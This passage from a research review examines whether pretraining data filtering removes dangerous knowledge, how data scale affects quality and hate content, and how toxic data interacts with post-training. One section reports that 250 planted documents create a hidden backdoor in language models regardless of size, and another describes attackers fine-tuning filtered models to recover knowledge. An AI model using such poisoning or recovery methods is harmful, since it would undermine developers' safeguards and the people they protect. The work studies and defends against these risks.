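Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

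O'Brien and colleagues tried to improve on filtering by rewriting the dangerous papers to contain false information and adding them to the training data, hoping the models would learn the wrong facts. Instead, scores on the biology questions often went up. The researchers suspected that the false papers had made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

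In the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) described an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its target was broader and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents.

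The filter reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the model's margin over the guessing score of 25% fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Two-thirds of the measurable knowledge remained. By the same calculation, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 35% to 50% of what the multiple-choice questions measured. The two results are therefore closer than "33%" and "near chance" suggest, although the studies used different questions and the Anthropic models had less measurable knowledge to lose.

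Chen and colleagues compared several settings of the filter and selected one. At that setting, they found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or harmless chemistry and biology. More aggressive settings reduced scores in chemistry and biology, and the mathematics results were noisy. Training a second pair of models would give better evidence of whether the filter causes no loss at the chosen setting.

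The study also found that a classifier can do well in testing and still make a poor filter. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of recognising dangerous text. They had no labelled documents, so they asked a Claude model to write harmful and harmless ones. The same Claude model, working from written rules, classified these most accurately. It scored 0.96, where 1 means catching everything with no false alarms. A much smaller model, trained on examples, scored 0.94.

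The Claude model was too expensive to run on all the data, so Chen and colleagues tried a two-step filter that combined it with the small classifier. Models trained on data filtered this way did slightly *better* on the dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data, probably because real web pages differ from documents a language model writes on request. Chen and colleagues went back to using the small classifier alone.

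### Filtering words instead of documents

Both studies removed whole documents, which can discard harmless text along with the dangerous parts. A page about growing vegetables in water may have one sentence about salmonella, and a document filter has to keep or discard the entire page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they used medicine as the knowledge to remove and treated biology as the most closely related knowledge to keep.

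The study compared two methods of filtering medical tokens. With loss masking, the milder method, the model reads the tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. Removal also replaces each token with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Labelling individual tokens by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They identified 600 medical features and marked each token that strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the marks to neighbouring tokens with weaker medical activity, to capture a whole phrase like "insert the catheter" and not only its last word. Finally, they trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels across the whole dataset with little compute.

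Rathi and Radford measured how well each filtered model predicted medical text, then calculated how much computing power it would take to train an unfiltered model that did equally well. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal had the same effect as cutting the computing power by a factor of more than 7,000. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew from 61 million parameters to 1.8 billion.

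The factor of 7,000 measures the prediction of medical text, which the method directly interferes with, so it doesn't mean that the model is 7,000 times less useful to someone with a medical question. Rathi and Radford also gave the largest models questions from Indian and American medical exams, and the filtered models scored close to chance. When the same models were asked common health questions, those trained with token filtering gave correct answers at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One token-filtered model said that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Document filtering had a weaker effect on these written answers.

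Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. In a separate test with smaller models, Rathi and Radford varied how much each filter removed. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering always reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

Toxicity filtering had made models worse at recognising toxic text, so Rathi and Radford checked whether filtering out medical content made models worse at recognising it. They trained each model to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

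Rathi and Radford suspect that token filtering makes the task easy because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words in unpleasant ways, so that distinction wouldn't help there. The filtered models did struggle to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would have trouble getting one to refuse questions about one field but discuss the other.

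### Confining a subject to parameters that can be deleted

All these filters depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford changed some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Removing anything remotely suspicious can make up for a poor classifier, but it does more harm to the knowledge the model is supposed to keep. Rathi and Radford also warned that the benefits of scale might eventually reverse, since a very capable model could learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

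In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues proposed a way round this called selective gradient masking. It is a form of gradient routing, an earlier method meant to keep different abilities in different parts of a model. Normally, each training example produces a gradient, a list of small adjustments to all the model's parameters. In selective gradient masking, the developer reserves some parameters for the forget domain. When the model trains on a document labelled as dangerous, the training program sets the adjustments to all other parameters to zero, so only the reserved ones change. After training, the developer deletes the reserved parameters, which should remove most of the dangerous knowledge.

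Selective gradient masking has an advantage over ordinary filtering when a dangerous document has no label. Filtering leaves the document in the training data, and the whole model learns from it. With masking, the reserved parameters have already learned from labelled examples to predict similar text. They contribute most to predicting the new document, so they also receive much of the adjustment, even though nothing forces it to go there. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing biology knowledge from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, masking gave a better trade-off than filtering between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge.

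The developer can also keep the complete model for trusted users alongside the one with the parameters deleted. However, the method requires changing how the model trains, while a filter changes only the data. Developers also can't tell from small models how neatly the knowledge in a very large one would separate.

### OpenAI's result and Moonshot's

The least favourable of the August 2025 studies concerned gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) mainly examined how dangerous the model could become if someone deliberately trained it to cause harm, but also covered the effect of filtering. OpenAI had removed harmful content from the pretraining data with an existing filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, and had cut several biology datasets to about half their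 size.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model, trained without this filtering of biology data. The two scored similarly on general science and mathematics tests. The researchers trained both to stop refusing requests, so that refusals wouldn't hide the models' knowledge. They expected gpt-oss to do worse at biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

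This is weak evidence against filtering in general. The two models differed in more than their data, so some other difference could have made up for the missing biology. A model can also still learn about a subject after a developer removes half the material on it, because most important facts appear in many documents. Rathi and Radford found that filters lose much of their effect when they miss even a small share of the material they are meant to remove, and here the developer deliberately kept a large share of the biology. The result does show that a mild reduction in biology data, of the kind a company might find commercially acceptable, may achieve very little.

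Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about gpt-oss in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They suggest that success may depend on the filter's details, and add that precise comparisons are difficult because companies rarely publish how much data they removed. Several of them also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so they had a stake in the question.

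The largest model with a published comparison is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. Moonshot removed data related to hacking because it did not want an open-weight release to extend what attackers can do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, while a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%. K3.1 Pro still did better than the company's previous model.

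The filter therefore reduced the score by about a tenth. If the score is the share of tasks that a model completed, the same change doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Filtering limited the increase in risk from one model to the next, but an attacker who downloaded K3.1 Pro would still get a more capable hacking tool than the previous Kimi model.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from pretraining. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot removed the data from both its training corpus and its reinforcement learning tasks. But Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says the model has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in its post-training. If that is right, the pretraining data may have been much the same for both versions in Moonshot's test, and the result is weak evidence about the kind of filtering that O'Brien and colleagues studied.

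Hacking may also be harder to filter out than biology. Most of the skills a model needs to exploit a program, such as reading code and noticing mistakes, are also needed to write and repair one. Moonshot wanted to keep those skills, and the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding. Casper and colleagues list computer security as a case where nobody yet knows whether filtering can remove the ability to attack without also removing the ability to defend.

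### What "no cost" was measured on

These studies all tested something outside the forget domain, but some looked much closer to its border than others.

| Source | Effect on the forget domain | Closest harmless subject | Effect there |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Near chance on cloze, 34% to 37% on multiple choice | School and college biology | Minor effects on general tests overall |
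| Chen and colleagues | 33.7% to 30.8% | Chemistry and biology | No significant loss at the chosen setting |
| Rathi and Radford | Near chance on two sets of exam questions | Biology | Slight loss |
| AsiaOne, on Moonshot | 90.5% to 81.0% | General coding | The company says it kept these skills |

General tests are poor at detecting the damage from filtering. MMLU, a popular exam that O'Brien and colleagues used, covers 57 subjects, including law, history and philosophy, so a model could lose most of its knowledge of virology with little change in its overall score. O'Brien and colleagues therefore reported scores on two separate parts of the exam, one with no biology and one with only school and college biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of both because these subjects overlap heavily with the WMDP questions.

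That was a reasonable decision, since they were trying to remove some of that knowledge. But virologists and geneticists are the most likely to notice what a filter removed, and the two parts leave out their subjects. *Deep Ignorance* is therefore good evidence that a filtered model can still help a student with biology homework, but it doesn't show whether the model could help someone who develops vaccines. None of these studies measured how useful a filtered model is to working scientists.

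There are signs that filtering out dangerous knowledge also weakens harmless knowledge of closely related subjects. Chen and colleagues lost harmless chemistry and biology when they filtered more aggressively, and Rathi and Radford saw a slight loss in biology even with their most precise method. Anthropic seems to have become less optimistic. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, later wrote on X that Anthropic had considered filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons and decided that it wasn't the right fit. Wei explained that removing only the most specific information had fairly small effects, and that going much further would probably have meant removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would have made the models much less useful for science. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models get better at looking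 things up.

Wei gave no figures, so it's hard to say how much Wei's account should count against the published experiments. But it concerns far more capable models than those experiments used, and Anthropic had good reason to want filtering to work. Anthropic's published result, in which two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained, also fits the account fairly well.

One possible answer is to give different users different levels of access. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a complete one. The company could make the complete model by training the filtered one further on the missing material, which would be much cheaper than starting again. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler option: letting approved scientists connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive papers, since the model can still use information in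 its prompt. Both ideas work only while the company controls access, so they don't help with open-weight models, where filtering is most useful.

### The verdicts

The weak expectation was that filtering would reduce dangerous knowledge and mostly spare the rest. This held in small and medium-sized models, where three groups compared models trained with and without a filter. Each found that filtering clearly reduced knowledge of the targeted subject, with little or no loss elsewhere. The evidence for the most capable models is unsettled. *Deep Ignorance* used models about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, OpenAI's comparison was too loose to settle much, and Moonshot's may not have tested pretraining at all. Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models are a separate case because they learn from biological sequences rather than text.

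Filtering did not meet the strong expectation that it would remove all of the targeted knowledge and leave the rest intact. Some of the targeted knowledge remained in the Anthropic models, and performance in biology, a neighbouring subject, fell slightly in Rathi and Radford's. The cloze results in *Deep Ignorance* come closest to meeting the expectation, but the same models scored above chance on multiple-choice questions, and nobody separately tested their knowledge of the subjects closest to the filtered one.

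Even so, these results changed how researchers thought about filtering. The toxicity studies had suggested that it was imprecise and had unwanted side effects. In 2025 Maini and colleagues went further, with evidence that models trained on text filtered for harmful content could be easier to attack after safety training than models trained on unfiltered text. They suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

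O'Brien and colleagues proposed that this is true of propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise information and can emerge from many kinds of text. They thought it was not true of precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents. Casper and colleagues later made a slightly different distinction. In their view, filtering gives lasting protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets toxicity or a very narrow scientific topic. This is inconvenient for developers, who would much prefer to remove a narrow topic and keep the rest of the field.

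Opinion may now be too favourable to filtering. O'Brien (2026), whose earlier study was among the most encouraging, worries that companies now treat filtering as a complete solution for open-weight models.

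## Do data choices matter less as datasets and models grow?

Filtering a dataset is only worthwhile if its contents affect the finished model, and many researchers expected that effect to shrink with scale. This expectation combined three separate claims: a large enough dataset compensates for noisy labels, such as captions that don't match their pictures; harmful content becomes diluted as a dataset grows; and a larger model is less affected by any small part of its data. All three involve a small amount of bad material among a lot of good material, so it was easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the others. But noisy captions mainly affect accuracy, and accuracy tests don't measure whether a model has become more or less harmful.

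### Trading quality for size

Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, took its captions from alt-text, the descriptions that web pages attach to their images. Its creators cleaned the data heavily and kept about 3 million image-caption pairs. Jia and colleagues at Google collected data the same way but skipped most of the cleaning, which left them with 1.8 billion pairs. They used these to train ALIGN, a model that learns to distinguish a picture's own caption from those of other pictures. It can then find the picture that fits a description, or choose the label that fits a picture.

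ALIGN did about as well as CLIP, a similar OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs that had been selected more carefully. On ImageNet, a standard test of naming the main object in a photograph, ALIGN scored 76.4% and CLIP 76.2%, though neither had trained on the test's own examples. ALIGN was clearly better at finding a photograph from its description, scoring 75.7% against CLIP's 68.7% on one benchmark.

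The two models also differed in design, so a smaller experiment gives better evidence about the effect of noise. Jia and colleagues trained the same model on the 3 million clean pairs and on random samples of their own noisy data. The ImageNet column below shows how often the most similar labelled picture had the right label.

| Training data | ImageNet | Finding a picture's caption | Finding a caption's picture |
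|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million clean pairs | 48.7% | 18.9% | 15.5% |
| 3 million noisy pairs | 41.3% | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| 6 million noisy pairs | 47.9% | 15.8% | 11.9% |
| 12 million noisy pairs | 51.4% | 23.8% | 17.5% |

At equal size, the noisy data did much worse than the clean data. Doubling the noisy data nearly closed the gap on ImageNet, and quadrupling it gave better results than the clean data on every measure. A clean pair was therefore worth between two and four noisy ones, at least at this size. Because noisy pairs are much cheaper to collect, using more of them looked like a very good tradeoff.

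Adding more data helped less as the dataset grew. Training on all 1.8 billion pairs rather than a random tenth of them raised the same model's ImageNet score from 68.8% to 69.3%, and its score for finding captions from 52.0% to 55.4%. ALIGN's data also had some filtering. Besides pornography, Jia and colleagues removed captions attached to more than ten images, which are often junk like "1920x1080", and captions that were very short or very long.

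### Filtering the same pool at the same cost

The ALIGN experiments compared training on 1.8 billion noisy pairs with training on 3 million clean ones. They didn't test the practical choice for a developer who already has the noisy pairs, which is whether to train on all of them or only the best ones.

In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) collected 12.8 billion image-text pairs, fixed the training program and the computing budget, and varied only which pairs they trained on. Every model at a given scale was trained on the same number of examples, so a model with a smaller dataset went through it several times. Their best filter at the larger scales kept a pair only if CLIP rated the match between picture and caption in the top 30% and the picture resembled those in ImageNet. About 11% of the pairs passed.

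| Pairs in the pool | Pairs kept | ImageNet, no filter | ImageNet, filtered | Share of errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 1.4 million | 2.5% | 3.9% | 1% |
| 128 million | 14 million | 17.6% | 29.7% | 15% |
| 1.28 billion | 140 million | 45.9% | 63.1% | 32% |
| 12.8 billion | 1.4 billion | 72.3% | 79.2% | 25% |

The filtered data gave better results at every scale. At the largest scale, the model trained on it also outperformed one that others had trained on a different set of 2.3 billion pairs with nine times the computing power. Size still mattered, since larger random subsets of the pool always did better than smaller ones, but a well-chosen ninth of the pool did better than the whole pool.

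The table contains only weak evidence that filtering matters less at larger scales. The gain from filtering fell from 17.2 percentage points at the second-largest scale to 6.9 at the largest, partly because a model that already gets most answers right has less room to improve. The share of errors that filtering eliminated fell less, from 32% to 25%, and it had been rising until then.

ImageNet scores also overstate the benefit of a filter that looks for pictures resembling ImageNet. Across all 38 tests, the average at the largest scale rose from 62.1% to 66.3%, a smaller but still clear gain. Even the "unfiltered" pool excluded the roughly 19% of downloaded pairs that Gadre and colleagues' classifiers had marked as having explicit images or unsafe text, so the results don't show what happens when a developer leaves that material in.

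In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of contest for language models, with 240 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their best filter was a simple classifier that favoured pages resembling answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. They tested it on models with about 7 billion parameters, using a combined score on which 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Training on the top 10% of pages gave a score of 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. A model trained for longer, with some mathematics and code added to the filtered text, scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66%, but training it took 6.6 times as much computing power.

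Li, Fang and colleagues also trained the classifier on Wikipedia, books and web pages like those OpenAI had used as examples of good text for GPT-3, and the resulting score was 37.5. GPT-3, released in 2020, was probably the best-known argument for scale, but OpenAI had also filtered the model's web text for quality. Advocates of scale were therefore curating data too, and the disagreement was about how much curation was worth doing.

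### The case for filtering less

Later work has mostly confirmed that filtering training data makes models more capable. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained models of several sizes from scratch, each on 172 billion tokens of web text. The models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight common tasks than those trained on a random sample.

However, most of the benefit of quality filters seems to come from removing bad text, which may not be how their designers expected them to work. The filters usually select pages that resemble a small collection of good writing. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), by researchers at Apple and Oxford, reports that the selected pages can produce a better model than the collection itself, even when the collection is large enough to train on. The paper's explanation is that the filter would also reject some of the supposedly good documents in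 the collection. A developer may not need to be very selective to remove the bad text.

How selective a filter should be depends on scale. Li, Fang and colleagues had found that datasets which did well with small models usually did well with larger ones too, so a developer could reasonably choose a filter by testing it on small models. However, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of the documents, and found that keeping 3% was best at small computing budgets but progressively lighter filters overtook it as budgets grew. A developer who used small models to decide how strict a filter should be would therefore make it too strict for a large model.

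*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) extends this trend to its limit and concludes that, with enough computing power, "the best data filter is no data filter". In its experiments, large models that trained for long enough did better when poor text was left in their training data. The title refers to an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that methods built on human judgement eventually lose to simpler ones that make better use of computing power.

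The finding applies to developers who have plenty of computing power but not enough text. If they filter, they have to train on the remaining text repeatedly, and a large model may learn more from a mediocre page it hasn't seen than from a tenth pass over a good one. Repetition is probably only part of the explanation, because the 2025 experiments showed the same shift towards lighter filtering when models trained on each document only once. The paper suggests that larger models are better at learning from noisy but varied text.

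So the contents of a dataset may matter less for ability as models grow, but this evidence doesn't justify abandoning filtering. The 2025 experiments didn't reach a scale at which the best choice was close to no filter. When the model stayed the same size and was only trained for longer, the shift toward weaker filtering was much more gradual, so a company making a small, cheap model still has good reason to filter strictly. Large developers still filter too. Reflection, for example, filtered Beam's web text heavily.

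These studies measured what models can do, and their results don't apply to harm. Filters meant to keep a subject out of a model have so far become more effective with scale. Rathi and Radford found this with medical text, and Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend in protein models.

### A constant rate means more harmful items

Growth dilutes a dataset's harmful content only if the added data is cleaner than the original. Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 captions on the web is hateful (an invented figure). A random sample of 400 million captions would include about 400,000 hateful ones, and a random sample of 2 billion would include about 2 million, which is five times as many but the same share. To keep the number at 400,000, the share in the larger dataset would have to fall to 1 in 5,000.

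Whether the share or the number of harmful examples matters depends on the harm. If a person's photograph appears with an abusive caption, billions of harmless captions don't reduce the harm to that person. A model's general habits may depend more on the share, because developers usually decide in advance how many examples to train it on. With either dataset, 13 billion training examples would include about 13 million hateful ones. Each hateful caption would appear about 32 times with the smaller dataset and six or seven times with the larger one.

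Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, measured the share in two real datasets. LAION, a non-profit organisation, had drawn both from Common Crawl. LAION-400M contains about 400 million image-text pairs, and LAION-2B-en contains 2.3 billion with English text. The researchers sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger one. They ran them through Pysentimiento, an open-source classifier that estimates the probability that a text is hateful, aggressive, or targeted at particular people. They then calculated what they called the hate content rate:

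hate content rate = 100 × (captions that score above the threshold) ÷ (captions checked)

At a threshold of 0.5, 0.298% of captions were flagged in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en. The increase is about 15% in relative terms, or about five more flagged captions in every 10,000. Birhane and colleagues reported a more cautious "nearly 12%", which compares the top of the smaller dataset's margin of error (0.304%) with the bottom of the larger one's (0.341%).

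At these rates, the full LAION-400M dataset would contain about 1.2 million flagged captions, and the full LAION-2B-en about 8 million. If the rate had stayed at 0.298%, the larger dataset would still have had 6.9 million. Growth in dataset size therefore accounts for roughly five-sixths of the increase, and the higher rate accounts for the rest, though it attracted most of the attention.

LAION also gave each image a score so that users could remove explicit pictures. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the audit, applied the recommended threshold to its sample of LAION-2B-en, and 0.24% of the remaining captions still counted as hateful. Some extremely abusive captions, including ones about sexual violence against women, accompanied harmless pictures, so a filter that examines only images can't detect them.

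### Did growth cause the increase?

Two datasets are too few to establish that size itself raises the rate, and LAION changed more than the size. LAION only included pairs with a minimum CLIP score, which measures how well the picture and caption match, and it lowered that minimum from 0.30 for the smaller dataset to 0.28 for the larger one. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible cause, and also suggest that LAION may have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of the web as it expanded. Either would mean that LAION's choices about what to include raised the rate. But accepting worse data is one of the easiest ways to get more data, so other datasets may well get worse as they grow.

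The result also depends on a single classifier. Pysentimiento scored a political headline about Biden's spending and "illegal immigrants" 0.90 for hatefulness, and it scored pornographic captions even higher. If LAION-2B-en contained more political news or more pornography, its rate would rise without any increase in racism. Birhane and colleagues acknowledged that, as far as they knew, nobody had studied how the classifier performs on different varieties of English or on particular topics. They asked others to repeat the audit with different tools.

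### How the models labelled faces

Birhane and colleagues also tested models trained on each dataset. They used the largest CLIP design that had a version trained on each one, with 428 million parameters, and showed both versions photographs of 597 people in identical grey T-shirts. For each face, the model chose the best of eight captions. One was "a photo of a human being", and the others called the person an animal, one of three kinds of ape, a thief, a criminal or a suspicious person. The researchers gave the same test to OpenAI's original version, trained on a private dataset.

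| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | All faces labelled "human being" | Black women labelled "criminal" | Black men labelled "criminal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 75.3% | 13.4% | 22.1% | 20.4% |
| LAION-400M | 73.9% | 18.6% | 21.2% | 14.0% |
| LAION-2B-en | 75.4% | 9.4% | 41.3% | 77.4% |

With the larger LAION dataset, ImageNet accuracy improved by 1.5 points, but the share of Black men whom the model labelled as criminals rose more than fivefold. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have thought the larger dataset was better. Birhane and colleagues point out that the ALIGN paper tested the effect of dataset size only on ImageNet and one retrieval benchmark, neither of which would reveal a problem like this.

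*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) applied the same test to 14 versions of five CLIP designs and found more mixed results. In the large design, the probability of the "criminal" label rose with the larger dataset, by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller designs, it fell by 20% and 47%. Larger models may learn more of the stereotypes in a larger dataset, but all the evidence of an increase comes from one design, and it would take several large designs to show this.

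The comparison is also uneven, because the large model's LAION-2B-en version had trained on about 32 billion examples and its LAION-400M version on about 13 billion. In their 2024 paper, Birhane and colleagues said that differences in training probably influenced the results, and that someone could easily reverse them by choosing different labels or a different model. "Human being" is also an odd caption for an ordinary photograph of a person, and the test included no more natural option. For these reasons, the exact percentages mean little, but the audits do show that a larger dataset can improve a model's accuracy while making its treatment of some people worse.

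Another team's paper, *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024), found a related pattern in how CLIP models judge people's character from their faces. Models trained on larger datasets tended to have biases whose structure more closely resembled that of human biases. This is what one would expect if random errors in captions cancel out but shared stereotypes don't.

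### Small amounts of bad data in larger models

Even if the share of harmful material stays constant, a larger model might be less affected by any particular piece of it. Researchers studying poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in training data, had often assumed something similar. Earlier experiments gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the data. Even 0.1% of a very large dataset is more text than most attackers could plant, so larger models looked safer.

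*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted the same number of harmful documents in each model's training data, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

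Just 250 harmful documents were enough to create a hidden fault in models of every size tested. These documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean text from half to double the usual amount while keeping model size fixed, and this made little difference. They had expected that more clean text might weaken the effect of the harmful documents, and that larger models might need fewer examples to learn something. In these experiments, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

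If an effect depends on the number of harmful documents rather than their share of the dataset, growth can increase the risk even when the share stays the same. A dataset that grows fivefold with the same share of harmful material contains five times as many documents that could produce the effect.

This result is limited evidence about real attacks. The fault the researchers created was harmless. The affected models wrote nonsense in certain circumstances and otherwise behaved normally. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and notes that earlier research found more complex behaviour harder to produce. In a separate test, the fault weakened when the model continued training on clean text. Attackers also have to get their documents into the dataset, and the fault has to survive post-training.

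The fault was also unusual because nothing else in the training data counteracted it. By contrast, 250 racist web pages would be outnumbered by other pages about the same people, so they probably wouldn't noticeably change how a large model writes about race. The result is more relevant to narrow, distinctive material, such as a technical fact that appears in only a few documents. It somewhat supports Rathi and Radford's warning about the few examples that a filter misses.

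### The verdicts

The weak form of the claim that scale compensates for noisy labels *held*. Jia and colleagues showed that a much larger noisy dataset could beat a small clean one on ordinary tests of accuracy, and later work hasn't contradicted them. The strong form, that the contents of a large dataset hardly matter for accuracy, *failed* in the controlled comparisons of 2023 and 2024. It is *unsettled* whether the strong form will become true for developers who have far more computing power than they have text to use it on. Opinion has moved back towards scale since *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* appeared in May 2026, but large developers haven't yet changed their practice to match.

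The claim that scale dilutes harmful content *failed*. Adding data dilutes harmful content only if the new data is cleaner than the old, and in the best-studied case it was slightly worse. The opposite claim, that larger size makes datasets more hateful, is *unsettled*. It rests on one classifier and two datasets that LAION filtered differently, and the evidence that larger datasets make models worse comes from a single large model design.

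The claim that larger models are less affected by a small part of their data *failed* for the simple faults that Souly and colleagues tested in models of up to 13 billion parameters. It is *unsettled* for more harmful behaviour and for models the size of today's leading systems.

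## Does post-training make the choice of pretraining data unimportant?

As chatbots replaced raw language models, a new argument emerged that people could worry less about pretraining data because post-training can correct whatever a model learns from it. The weak version of this argument is that post-training reduces the effects of bad data enough for developers to leave some of it in. The strong version is that the choice of pretraining data no longer matters for safety.

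There is a reasonable case for relying on post-training, since few people use a base model directly and what matters is how the finished model behaves. Longpre and colleagues found that their toxicity filters made models worse at recognising abuse. They suggested that developers use pretraining to make models good at identifying toxicity, since other methods could curb toxic output later. A model that can recognise abuse might even be easier to steer away from producing it.

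### Adding 4chan on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that last idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of text from C4 and varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussion. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

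The raw models generally became more toxic as the share of 4chan data rose. They also became better at detecting toxicity, and a moderate amount of 4chan data slightly improved their general knowledge scores.

Li, Chen and colleagues then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful answers. They also tried steering, in which they found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushed the activity the other way as the model wrote. Finally, they trained the models further, using either supervised fine-tuning on example answers or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on Gehman's sentence openings and on ToxiGen, a set of texts about minority groups.

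| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Gehman's openings, clean data | Gehman's openings, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

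The 4chan model started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic under every treatment, though supervised fine-tuning made little difference. With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the pretraining data came from 4chan. At higher shares, toxicity rose but stayed below that of the clean model.

The strong-steering row overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and this effect was larger for the 4chan model. Its loss (lower is better) rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88. It is fairer to compare the strongly steered clean model with the 4chan model under medium steering, where the 4chan model's loss was 2.85. The 4chan model was still far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on Gehman's openings (14.3 against 13.3). Weak steering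 raised both models' losses very little, and at that setting the 4chan model was clearly less toxic on both tests.

### Why toxic data might help

The proposed explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so some directions overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept *j*:

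entanglement of *i* = the maximum of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all *j* other than *i*

Here each *v* is a vector of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for religion, for example, pushing a model away from toxicity will also disturb what it writes about religion.

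In a toy model with 12 patterns to store in four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data was heavily entangled, and adding more examples of it reduced the entanglement. For Olmo-1B, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activity of each attention head, one of the model's small components. The classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25% 4chan data. But this model also had more heads with very high accuracy, which matters because the steering method changes only the 30 most accurate heads. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a classifier's accuracy doesn't directly measure entanglement.

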